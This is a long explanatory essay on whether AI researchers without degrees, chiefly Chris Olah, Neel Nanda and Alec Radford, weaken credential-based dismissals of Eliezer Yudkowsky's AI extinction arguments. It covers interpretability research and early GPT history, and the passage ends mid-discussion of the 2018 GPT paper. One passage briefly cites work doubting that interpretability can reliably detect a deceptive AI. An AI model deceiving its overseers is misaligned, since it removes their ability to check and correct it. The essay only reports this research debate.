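# AI researchers without degrees, and whether they weaken the dismissal of self-taught AI risk writers

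## Credentials and the dismissal of self-taught AI risk writers

The people who publicly warn that artificial intelligence could kill everyone include computer science professors, employees of the companies that build AI systems, and self-taught AI risk writers. The best known of the self-taught writers is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who left school as a child and has argued for more than twenty years that powerful AI will probably end human life. Critics object to his arguments, prose, policies and following, and some also object that he has no qualifications.

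A credential, in this dispute, is a bachelor's degree, a master's degree or a doctorate. Credentialism means treating a credential as necessary for being competent or worth hearing. Someone makes a credential-based dismissal when they reject or discount a person's claims because that person lacks a relevant credential.

Yudkowsky's defenders respond that some leading AI researchers have no doctorate, and a few have no degree at all. They argue that if these researchers can do first-rate work without the credential, lacking it cannot disqualify self-taught writers on AI risk.

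Chris Olah and Alec Radford are two such researchers. Olah works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from examples) and why it produces its outputs. Radford helped build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models in existence when they are released. It matters which credential a researcher lacks, because someone without a doctorate may still have spent four years at a university, whereas Yudkowsky has no degree at all.

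### What a doctorate involves

A doctorate in computer science usually takes five or six years in the United States and three or four in Britain. A supervisor, who is an established researcher, helps the student choose a problem and criticises the attempts to solve it. American students spend much of the first two years on courses and a qualifying examination. After that the work is research, and it ends in a thesis that must contain something new. Specialists question the candidate in person and can demand changes or refuse the degree. In America they are a committee of professors, and in Britain there are usually two, one of them from another university. In machine learning, the student has often already published parts of the thesis as conference papers that passed anonymous review.

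Readers who see "PhD" after a name tend to infer that the holder has been trained, and so knows the literature and methods and has picked up habits such as defining terms and looking for evidence against a favourite idea. They also assume the holder was selected, since admissions committees turned other applicants away and some students gave up. The degree would therefore be evidence of ability even if the student had learned nothing, which economists call signalling. Finally, they assume that people able to find faults in the holder's work have checked and approved at least one substantial piece of it.

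Universities usually provide training, selection and checking together, but these can be separated. A person can learn the methods alone, and a very able person may never apply to a university. Conference reviewers, or strangers who run the code, can also check the work.

A degree also gives little expertise outside its own subject. A student can finish a doctorate in machine learning without ever studying whether AI might cause a catastrophe. Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, ridicules the fear of extinction, while Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, shares it. Both hold doctorates and have decades of research experience, yet at least one of them is badly wrong.

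### Yudkowsky's schooling and his place in the debate

According to TIME (2023), Yudkowsky "did not attend high school or college". Gareth Watkins (2025), retelling Yudkowsky's own autobiography in the New Statesman essay *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, writes that "some form of burnout" ended Yudkowsky's time in mainstream education at age 11. These accounts agree, but the reviewer in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* writes that he dropped out of high school, which fits neither account and is probably a slip.

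In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Watkins, its first purpose was to create a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky then came to think that such a system might turn on people unless its builders could give it human values, and later that nobody would manage this in time. TIME counts him among the founders of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their creators want. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a community blog where he published much of his writing on the subject.

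Eliezer Yudkowsky took his case about AI risk to the general public only in 2023. The year before, he had announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at roughly zero. In February 2023 he went on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, and found the hosts more receptive than he had expected. In March he wrote an opinion article for TIME calling for a total halt to the development of powerful AI, under international agreements that would let governments "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." The article came up at a White House press briefing.

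He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The book appeared in September 2025 and became a bestseller. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, identifies three stated premises in the book: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail.

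Even Yudkowsky's opponents treat him as important. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on behalf of Mechanize, a company whose critics accuse it of helping to destroy the world. They concluded that the AI safety community had no standard argument to answer, so they turned to Yudkowsky as its "central figure". Reason's reviewer, also hostile, notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credits Yudkowsky with getting him interested in artificial general intelligence. A profile that DT Next's *DoomsdAI* carried in 2025 calls Yudkowsky "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher", and its writer recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him.

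### What the critics object to

Few named critics seem to have rejected Yudkowsky's claims in print on the grounds that he has no degree. This finding is tentative because it rests on a handful of reviews and essays, a small sample of what people have written about him. But these critics had every reason to use the argument, and they mostly did not.

Dave Karpf comes closest to this dismissal in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. Karpf, who studies political communication, recorded a conversation about Yudkowsky and Soares's book with Adam Becker, a science writer who had already reviewed it harshly in The Atlantic, and posted a list of their complaints. One is that Yudkowsky and Soares don't bother to define intelligence. Karpf concedes that academic discourse can be exhausting, but he thinks that people who skip this step end up with weak foundations for their arguments.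 Another is that Yudkowsky has practised futurism for decades without learning its rules. Becker adds that the book feels like the work of a "precocious teenager" who never outgrew his worst habits. The list does not mention degrees, but a supervisor or an examiner would try to correct these faults, and a reader could fairly take the whole list as a complaint about missing training.

Karpf's point about definitions is also open to challenge. Reason's reviewer quotes a definition of intelligence from the book, "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world", and raises a different objection. The reviewer argues that because the definition includes steering, any sufficiently intelligent system automatically counts as an agent that shapes the world, so the premise already contains the conclusion. This objection is better than Karpf's, and people can make or answer it without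 knowing anything about Yudkowsky's education.

The bluntest criticism of Yudkowsky's schooling comes from a reader's comment on Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, a 2023 article by Nirit Weiss-Blatt. The reader complains that many of the people predicting doom lack expertise in the field, and that Yudkowsky makes a virtue of having "no formal training of any kind beyond high school". He in fact had less schooling than that. The remark is more reasonable in context, because the reader thinks Yudkowsky argues from authority, claiming that since he is very clever, well trained in reasoning and finds the danger obvious, others should too. When a speaker offers himself as the evidence, it is fair to question his qualifications. The reader also promises to engage with any argument backed by reliable evidence, whoever makes it.

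Weiss-Blatt's own article lists seven marks of an "AI doomer", including invented scenarios, a lack of evidence, too much science fiction and appeals for money. She finds all seven in both Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, the co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. She also quotes LeCun as saying that "AI doomism" is coming to resemble an apocalyptic religion. The article does not mention schooling, and its charges about evidence and motive would apply equally to a professor.

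Watkins attacks Yudkowsky most personally. He denies that Yudkowsky is "a serious person" and mocks the autobiography for its picture of a clever boy outsmarting his teachers. But he bases his dismissal on the Harry Potter fan fiction, the admirers in Silicon Valley, and a fear of death that he sees behind all of Yudkowsky's work. His closest complaint about education is that Yudkowsky and his followers have not read *Finnegans Wake*. At the end he admits that he cannot say whether AI will one day kill everyone, so even if he is right about Yudkowsky, he has not refuted the book's claim.

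Other reviewers mention schooling only as biographical detail or leave it out of their case entirely. Reason's reviewer mentions Yudkowsky's dropping out in a paragraph on his influence and draws no conclusion from it. The Argument's reviewer sets aside who the author is on principle, since the only question worth a reader's time about a book that predicts everyone's death is whether it is correct. The reviewer accepts the premise about the power of a superintelligence but finds that the book barely defends two assumptions it needs: that nobody can soon build such a system without giving it long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for further warning signs makes no sense. Lawfare's critique similarly calls the central thesis unproven.

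How much to trust Yudkowsky's own estimates is a separate question. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* argues against relying on them in particular, though the writer thinks that the risk deserves extremely serious attention and that many other experts worry about it. This doubt is limited to how much weight his confidence deserves, and a reader can discount that confidence heavily while still having to deal with his reasons.

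Yudkowsky's degree of confidence matters because concern about AI is common among people with conventional careers in the field. David Shariatmadari's Guardian article, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, cites a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. Among those who had thought about the question a good deal, it was 9%. Yudkowsky's figure is above 99%. Shariatmadari faults him for a failed forecast about nanotechnology and for standing outside the scientific consensus, such as it is, but still urges people to read the book. Employees of Anthropic, one of the companies building frontier models, have now said openly that the kind of AI they work on could kill billions of people within a few years. Cal Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* disputes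 their claim directly, arguing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is able to create a superintelligence. Pointing to Yudkowsky's lack of degrees would not have answered these employees.

### Three versions of the dismissal

"He has no degree" can express quite different beliefs, and different evidence would count against each.

The strict version of the dismissal is pure credentialism, the view that nobody can be competent in the field without a degree because no other route supplies the training. A single competent person without a degree is enough to refute it. It is also unclear which field is meant. If it is machine learning, researchers without degrees are direct counterexamples. If it is the risk of extinction from machines that nobody has yet built, it is hard to name a degree that would qualify anyone, and a critic who insisted on one would have to dismiss the optimistic professors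 as well as Yudkowsky.

The statistical version of the dismissal is more modest. It holds that people without degrees are less often right about technical matters, so a reader should start out sceptical. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 in 100 bold technical claims from people with doctorates prove correct, and 10 in 100 from people without. A reader who knows nothing else about a claim should begin at 30% or 10%, then adjust as evidence comes in. A few brilliant exceptions do not refute this, since they are already counted among the 10. A better choice of comparison group can undermine it, however. Yudkowsky has no degree, but he has worked on one question for two decades, and specialists discuss his ideas. The success rate of that much smaller group may be quite different, and it cannot be inferred from the figure for everyone without a doctorate.

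In the output version of the dismissal, critics object to a lack of checked research output and treat a degree only as a proxy for it. Research output here means papers, code, models and methods that other specialists can inspect, rerun or build on. These critics would drop the objection for someone with no schooling but a strong body of such work, and would keep it for a professor who made claims about AI risk without any. Commenters in online debates about Yudkowsky have argued that an idea with such large consequences should have gone through the peer review that scientists normally demand, and that his has not had enough. Weiss-Blatt and Reason's reviewer make a similar complaint about missing evidence, although neither mentions a degree as a proxy.

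The output version of the dismissal focuses on Yudkowsky's papers and forecasts. Other researchers can rerun an experiment on a neural network to check the result. Much of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concerns a machine that does not exist, so specialists can examine the reasoning for gaps, as the reviewer for The Argument did, but they have no experiment to rerun. A critic then has to decide whether that counts against the writer or comes with the subject, and so would be a problem for anyone, with or without a doctorate.

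## Case evidence: interpretability researchers without a doctorate

Chris Olah is an obvious example for Yudkowsky's defenders, since he has no degree and did much to establish interpretability as a field. He co-founded Anthropic and leads its interpretability research. Neel Nanda, who has led similar work at Google DeepMind, has a degree but no doctorate. Other specialists can inspect, rerun and dispute much of their published work, so nobody has to take their competence on trust.

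### Olah's route into research

Olah told most of his story in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. While still at school, he joined HackLab, a shared technology workshop in Toronto. Another member, the security researcher Byron Sonne, was probing the security arrangements for the June 2010 G20 summit in Toronto and recorded where temporary cameras went up. Police raided Sonne's house, found a hobby chemistry and electronics lab, and decided that he was making bombs.

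Olah, a first-year mathematics student at the University of Toronto, knew Sonne only slightly, but he had more free time than the other members, so he went to the bail hearings and took notes. He then took a year off to attend the trial. He doubts he helped much, and thinks his most useful contribution was a transcript of a police interrogation that let the lawyers click a line to jump to that moment in the video. The court acquitted Sonne of all charges on 15 May 2012.

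Olah probably dropped out in 2011, at about 18. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *Who is Chris Olah*, a Fortune profile, that he left about a year into his studies and won a fellowship a year later, in 2012. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, says in his introduction that Olah dropped out in 2009, which cannot be right if he left because of the Sonne case. Police arrested Sonne in June 2010, in the days before the summit, according to York University's *Tweeting the Evidence in R v Sonne* (2012), and Boing Boing's *Trial of Byron Sonne* (2011) dates from November 2011.

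That award was the Thiel Fellowship, which PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel set up to pay young people to pursue their own projects instead of going to university. It paid Olah $100,000 over two years. He spent the first year on 3D printers and free design software for them, hoping to help end scarcity. Then he met Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks and tried out the material in a seminar series in Toronto. Nielsen's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists a doctorate in physics and, from 2008 to 2015, independent research outside any university. Olah says Nielsen treated him like one of his graduate students for six months or a year.

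Olah also began writing to laboratories. When Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, advertised for doctoral students, Olah spent about a week on his email. Bengio accepted him even though he had no bachelor's degree, but Olah turned the place down. After he gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean took him on as an intern at Google Brain, then a research group of about 30 people. The internship lasted two years and led to a permanent job. The other interns were doctoral students and much older than he was. When he tried to befriend doctoral students, some assumed he had a PhD, called him "Dr. Olah" and asked to be his intern.

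He moved to OpenAI in 2018 to build an interpretability team, and left at the end of 2020 with the colleagues who founded Anthropic. Accounts of his time at Google range from three years (Quiroz-Gutierrez) to his own "five-ish". About four years fits the other dates best.

### Substitute credentials

Olah has no doctorate but got much of what one provides. Nielsen and the staff of Google Brain trained him, and the Thiel Fellowship, Bengio and Google each selected him from many candidates. A selective fellowship, internship or job of this kind is a substitute credential because, like a degree, it is evidence of a person's ability, and Olah had several by about the age of 20.

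Olah thinks the fellowship's approval mattered more to him than its money. The adults around him had opposed his plans, but they "totally came around" once an outside organization had given him $100,000. Wiblin suggested that the award had served as a signal, as a degree would. Olah partly agreed, but added that people are frightened for someone they care about who is doing something strange, and that an outside sign of good sense calms them down.

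The fellowship could not fully replace a degree. Olah told 80,000 Hours that almost every American work visa requires an undergraduate degree, so he had to stay in Canada during the fellowship. He later entered on a visa for people of "extraordinary ability", which does not require one. He also missed out on the friendships and romances that come easily at university, a loss he did not understand at the time.

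Despite his own unconventional career, he thinks almost all of the young people who often email him to ask whether they should go to university should go, because working alone takes more self-discipline than most people have. He suggests that people who have already finished a large project of their own, with nobody making them do it, may do well outside university. Some of the fellows he saw thrive had finished a degree before they were 20. He advises anyone considering a doctorate in machine learning to compare the specific research groups open to them, in universities and in companies, and ask where they would learn most.

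Olah also limits this advice to certain fields. Nobody can practise law without credentials, and he "would be nervous" about a doctor without an MD. In machine learning, he found that most institutions care mainly about results, and one university even encouraged him to apply for a professorship. The difference makes sense because a patient cannot test a surgeon's work before the operation and may not survive a bad result, whereas a machine learning researcher can run a stranger's code in an afternoon and loses only that time if it fails.

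He also had some luck with timing. The field was small and growing fast when he entered it, which he says made entry easier. He did not think he was exceptional at machine learning or drawing, but few people could do both, and he first became known for his illustrated explanations of difficult ideas. An equally able 19-year-old starting today would face far more competitors, so the same route might not lead to the same career.

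### Feature visualization

Training a neural network to sort photographs produces millions of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each artificial neuron responds to the neurons before it. The network contains no written rule for recognising a dog. In a companion interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what these systems do, everybody would be scrambling to find out how.

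Feature visualization helps a researcher find out what one neuron responds to. The researcher starts with an image of random noise and feeds it to the trained network, whose weights stay fixed. Using the same calculus that engineers use to train networks, the researcher works out how to change each pixel to raise the neuron's activation, the number it produces. The researcher adjusts all the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats the process with the new image hundreds of times. If *x* is the image and *a*(*x*) the activation, each step replaces *x* with *x* + *η*∇*a*(*x*), where ∇*a*(*x*) is the list of slopes, one for each pixel, and *η* is a small step size.

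In this simple form, the method tends to produce an image that looks like television static but strongly excites the neuron. Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert described remedies in their 2017 article *Feature Visualization*. One is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. The finished images often show something recognisable, such as a curve, fur or a wheel.

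The work grew out of DeepDream, the hallucinatory pictures full of dogs' faces that spread across the internet in 2015. Mordvintsev discovered the effect at Google by exciting a whole layer of neurons at once, and Olah dropped his other projects to join him. They found they could also excite a single output category. The image for "barbell" had arms attached, because the network had partly learned to detect the person lifting it. Olah now thinks he and his colleagues did not really understand DeepDream when it made them famous. He compares it to somebody noticing that a lump of distorted glass magnifies things, before anyone has built a microscope.

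Other researchers have tested feature visualization and found weaknesses. In 2021 Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to judge which of two photographs would excite a neuron more. People chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations as a guide, compared with 50% for guessing, but 92% of the time when the guide was ordinary photographs that had strongly excited the neuron. Robert Geirhos and colleagues later built networks whose feature visualizations showed patterns unrelated to how the networks processed real photographs. Feature visualizations carry information, but a researcher needs other evidence before concluding what a neuron does.

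### A circuit for recognising cars

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and five colleagues argued that researchers could break neural networks down into circuits, small groups of connected neurons that carry out an identifiable step. They studied the weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers had built several years earlier.

One neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 responds to cars. Olah and his colleagues traced its strongest connections back to three neurons in the previous layer, and used feature visualization and sample photographs to identify these as detectors of windows, car bodies and wheels. Each connection is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, because the network checks for a feature at 25 nearby positions. Finding the feature at a given position excites the car neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

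- For windows, the weights are positive at the top of the grid and negative at the bottom.
- For wheels, they are positive at the bottom and negative at the top.
- For car bodies, they are positive, most strongly towards the bottom.

Together these weights match a car the right way up. They also yield testable predictions. A picture with wheels above windows should excite the neuron less than a normal car does, and reversing the wheel weights should make the neuron respond more strongly to wheels on top. InceptionV1 is public, so a sceptic can download it, read the same grids and check both.

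*Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In* both appeared in Distill, an online journal that Olah helped found. Acceptance by one's own journal is weak independent approval, and a critic could reasonably discount it. This makes outsiders' access to the network more important, because the critic would still have to explain the evidence in its weights.

Olah and his colleagues also reported that, in the same circuit, InceptionV1's next layer spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping it in a neuron devoted to cars. They called this superposition, and it means that researchers cannot simply go through a network one neuron at a time and write down what each is for.

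### From image networks to chatbots

Olah's later work at OpenAI included research on neurons that respond to a concept in several forms. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some neurons in CLIP, a model that connects text with images, fire for Spider-Man whether he appears in a photograph, in a drawing or as a written name. At Anthropic, the main subject became large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, and superposition is a serious obstacle in these models.

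Anthropic's researchers responded by training a second, simpler network to separate the neurons' mixed activity into many more features, each of which ideally stands for one thing. In 2024 they extracted millions of features from the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned that feature up, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes.

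By 2025 Olah and his colleagues were tracing chains of such features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which they published that March, describes how a model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found features for Texas active between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which supports the view that it had worked out the state first and then looked up the capital. However, they said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model was doing.

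Outsiders find this work harder to check than the car circuit because Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private. The company released its tracing tools in May 2025, so other researchers can confirm that the method works on smaller models with public weights. They still depend largely on Anthropic's account for the findings about Claude.

Olah made larger claims in a May 2026 speech, which Anthropic published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026). He said that his team keeps finding evidence of introspection inside AI models, structures that mirror results from human neuroscience, and internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief. He added that he does not know what this means. These claims warrant more caution than those about the car detector, because a reader can look up whether a wheel weight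 is positive, but deciding that an internal state mirrors grief takes a good deal of interpretation.

### Nanda and the network that learned to add

Neel Nanda has a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Cambridge but no doctorate. He worked at Anthropic under Olah, left to do independent research, and then joined Google DeepMind, where he was leading the mechanistic interpretability team in late 2025. Researchers in this branch of interpretability try to recover the actual procedures a network uses. Nanda's degree is in a closely related subject, and his time under Olah served as a substitute credential.

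His best-known result began as part of that independent research. Nanda, Lawrence Chan, Tom Lieberum, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt published it in 2023 as *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, but with 113 positions instead of 12. So 100 + 50 makes 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The training data contained the answers for 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first the network only memorised those answers. Much later in training, it began to answer the other pairs correctly, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

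Nanda and his colleagues found that the network had learned to turn each number into an angle and add by rotating, in three steps.

1. For an input *a*, the network computes sin(*wa*) and cos(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number, called a frequency, that sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. It does the same for the other input, *b*.
2. It multiplies and combines these values to get the sine and cosine of the sum. For the cosine, the rule is the one taught in school: cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
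3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answer would always score above 0.998, very close to the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. All five waves peak together only at the right answer, which scores 5 if they count equally. An answer that is too high by one scores about −2.

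This explanation could have been plausible but wrong, so Nanda and his colleagues tested it in several ways. They broke down the weights that encode the input numbers into waves and found that only a handful of frequencies mattered. The weights that produce the answers used sines and cosines of the same frequencies. Between these two sets of weights, about 85% of the 512 neurons in the main processing layer each closely followed a single frequency. The formula in step 3, with suitable weightings, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

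They also interfered with the computation. Removing the key frequencies from the network's output made its performance collapse, while removing all the other frequencies improved it slightly, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise or leftover memorisation. This is the strongest of their tests, because removing a pattern that merely accompanied the real computation would not have had that effect.

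Other specialists soon showed that networks do not all add the way Nanda's did, though his account of his own network still held. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, also from 2023, Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and Jacob Andreas found that modest changes to the network's design could lead it to learn a different procedure for the same sums.

### Doubts about full understanding

The modular addition network is tiny, and its task has an exact mathematical answer. Many researchers hoped to understand a chatbot just as completely, so that they could verify it was safe. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has a doctorate in physics, set a target for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

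Nanda had become more doubtful by May 2025, when he argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability was unlikely to provide high confidence that an advanced system was not deceiving people. He still thought it useful as one safeguard among several. That December, he and his DeepMind colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work on narrower safety problems, measuring whether their methods helped.

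An experiment earlier in 2025 had contributed to the change. Nanda's team compared two ways of detecting harmful intent in users' messages. One used features of the kind Anthropic had extracted from Claude. The other used a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained directly on the network's internal activity, and it did better. The result was unwelcome because the team had put a lot of work into such features, but they published it anyway.

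Nanda, who has a bachelor's degree, partly disagrees with Amodei, who has a doctorate, and with Olah, his former manager, who has neither. Ranking them by education would not help a reader decide who is right. The probe comparison helps a little, though it covered one type of task and does not prove that the more ambitious programme will fail.

### Olah at the Vatican

By 2026 Olah was known far beyond machine learning. On 25 May he spoke at the Vatican at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical. The encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, concerns AI and human dignity. The Holy See Press Office (2026) announced two of the other speakers as "Professor" and named their subjects and university departments. It gave Olah no academic title and introduced him as the co-founder of Anthropic and "head of research on the interpretability of artificial intelligence".

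*Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026), a report on the event by the Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, calls Olah a leading researcher in his field and "the scientist". It mentions that Professor Leocadie Lushombo holds a doctorate in theology but leaves out Olah's education. In the address that the Vatican published as *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the Pope thanked "Mr Olah" for accepting the invitation.

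Olah's position at Anthropic surely had a lot to do with this invitation, so his research alone doesn't explain it. Cardinal Pietro Parolin explained in his opening address, *Discorso di apertura* (2026), that the Church wanted to meet people who work inside the transformation AI is bringing about. An Associated Press report, carried as PBS's *Pope Leo XIV to launch his first encylical* (2026), linked the importance of Olah's presence to Anthropic's reputation for putting safety first. The company had recently reached a valuation of $965 billion, and Olah was worth just under $8 billion. A Vatican source told the National Catholic Reporter (2026) that the Church did not usually invite outsiders to such events.

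His work still made him a more natural choice than most technology executives. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, said in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical* that, of everyone in the industry, Olah was "probably the right person". Olah had published most of the work described above on image networks before Anthropic existed, and it helped put him in a position to co-found the company. His research led to his public standing indirectly, through a job and a fortune that few good researchers ever get.

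Olah told the audience that AI should not be left to people like himself. He said computer scientists who think they are the best people to handle it "are mistaken", because it raises questions of religion, philosophy and the humanities. He also asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing", because commercial and geopolitical pressures affect every frontier company, including his own. He did not say how a critic should become informed, or how anyone would recognise an informed critic.

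### Possibility and frequency

Olah is a well-documented counterexample to the strict claim that nobody can do first-rate machine learning research without a degree. Nanda is a counterexample only to the narrower claim about doctorates, and a critic who thinks researchers need some formal education in mathematics can accept his example and still hold that view. Nanda also learned part of his trade from Olah, so the two cases are not fully independent.

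Neither career shows how often people succeed this way. Suppose there are ten researchers like Olah. If 50 people tried to enter the field without a degree, one in five succeeded, but if 50,000 tried, only one in 5,000 did. A laboratory would be foolish to ignore such applicants in the first case. The ten biographies would be the same in both cases, and podcast hosts rarely interview the people who gave up. Olah hears from many people who are thinking of trying, and he tells nearly all of them to go to university.

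## Case evidence: frontier model builders without a doctorate

Alec Radford spent about three years at university and almost certainly has no degree. He is the best example Yudkowsky's defenders can take from frontier model development, because he led the 2018 paper on the first GPT model, from which ChatGPT descends. Keller Jordan, who devised a widely used training method with several colleagues, and Gabriel Petersson, who left secondary school and later joined OpenAI, are more recent examples, but the evidence about both is thinner.

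### Radford's education

Radford entered Olin College of Engineering in Massachusetts in 2011. *How a couple of Olin College students helped spark the AI chatbot* (Pressman, 2023), a Boston Globe article, reports that Radford and the other founders of the start-up Indico won backing from investors and "dropped out of Olin". *Continuum* (2016), the magazine of Cistercian Preparatory School, Radford's old school in Texas, is consistent with this account. It describes him in the summer of 2014 as a rising senior, meaning he was about to begin the last year of a four-year course, and mentions no degree.

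Many web pages nevertheless credit Radford with a bachelor's degree, and at least one database lists a doctorate. Loose wording probably explains some of this. *Alec Radford*, an online profile from Prometheans 100+, describes him as joining OpenAI "fresh out of Olin College" and adds that he "never finished a PhD". This wording suggests that he graduated and later started a doctorate, but there is no good evidence of either. Pressman's account deserves more trust because he interviewed one of Radford's co-founders and an Olin professor, although Radford did not comment.

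Radford therefore has no degree, like Olah, but he had far more formal teaching.

### From contests to OpenAI

At Olin, Radford and his friend Slater Victoroff entered contests on Kaggle, a website that scores entrants' predictions against hidden answers. In one contest, entrants predicted students' test results from how the students had played a video game. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto began winning image-recognition competitions, and Radford persuaded Victoroff that the approach had reached a critical point. Victoroff remembers the two of them "pounding away on deep learning" in a dorm room.

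Their public scores brought them work. Aidan McLaughlin, an Olin student who spent a summer at Indico, told Cistercian Preparatory School's magazine that companies began calling because everyone online could see how good the pair were. A student investment fund backed them in 2013. In August 2014 they entered Techstars, a programme for new companies, and in November they raised $3 million at its closing event.

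Radford moved to San Francisco in May 2016 to join OpenAI, which was then less than six months old. He described the job to the magazine as "a role kind of similar to joining a graduate program". The comparison is fair because he worked beside experienced researchers such as Ilya Sutskever, who had a doctorate from Toronto. He may also have had more freedom than most doctoral students. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company liked Radford and supported him in doing "whatever he wanted".

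The job was a substitute credential, but Radford had already published an influential paper by the time he got it.

### DCGAN and the wrong laboratory

That paper was *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, from November 2015. Radford wrote it with Luke Metz, also at Indico, and Soumith Chintala, who worked under LeCun at Facebook's AI lab. Researchers call the system DCGAN.

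It builds on an idea that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, in which two networks train against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers, *z*, into an image, *G*(*z*). A discriminator estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase log *D*(*x*) + log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))), where *D* is its estimate and *x* is a real photograph, and adjusts the generator to decrease the same quantity. If this goes well, the generator's images become harder to tell from photographs.

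Training often went badly because one network would overpower the other or the generator would produce nearly the same image every time. Radford and his co-authors tried many designs and found a set of rules that made training much steadier. For example, they let the networks learn how to shrink and enlarge images, where earlier designs had used a fixed method.

After training on about three million photographs of bedrooms, DCGAN generated small pictures of bedrooms that did not exist. It also generated faces. The researchers took the average *z* for pictures of smiling women, subtracted the average for women with neutral expressions, and added the average for men with neutral expressions. The generator turned the result into pictures of smiling men. This suggests that it had learned to represent smiling separately from sex, though nobody had labelled either for it.

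In April 2016 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, used DCGAN in a keynote speech to produce landscapes in the style of Romantic oil paintings. "This is from Yann LeCun's laboratory," he told the audience. Indico's staff were watching online, and Victoroff told Pressman that the mistake "just gutted us". Chintala told him that Indico had largely developed DCGAN, with Chintala as an adviser.

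Huang's error was partly understandable, because one of the three authors worked for LeCun. But he credited the famous institution and left out the unknown one. People who judge work by where it comes from risk making the same mistake. Anyone who opened the paper could correct him, because it lists Radford and Metz first, under Indico's name.

Victoroff believes the slight was a big reason Radford left Boston. Graham Brooks, who invested in Indico, thinks Radford's research was about to need more computing power than a small company could buy. Brooks is probably closer to the truth, because Radford moved only a month after the speech, and people rarely find a job and cross a continent that quickly.

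### The 2018 GPT paper

At OpenAI, Radford trained a network on Amazon reviews to predict each next character, and this alone taught it something about the reviews' meaning. In 2017 he and his colleagues reported that one of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable, although they had trained it without labels showing which reviews were.

The same year, Google researchers published the transformer, a new network design that handled long passages better than earlier ones. Radford began experimenting with it, and in June 2018 he, Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Sutskever published *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, which gave GPT its name.

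Researchers at the time usually built a separate system for each language task and trained it on hand-labelled examples. Such examples are expensive to produce, but ordinary text is plentiful. The paper's method used both kinds of data, in two stages.

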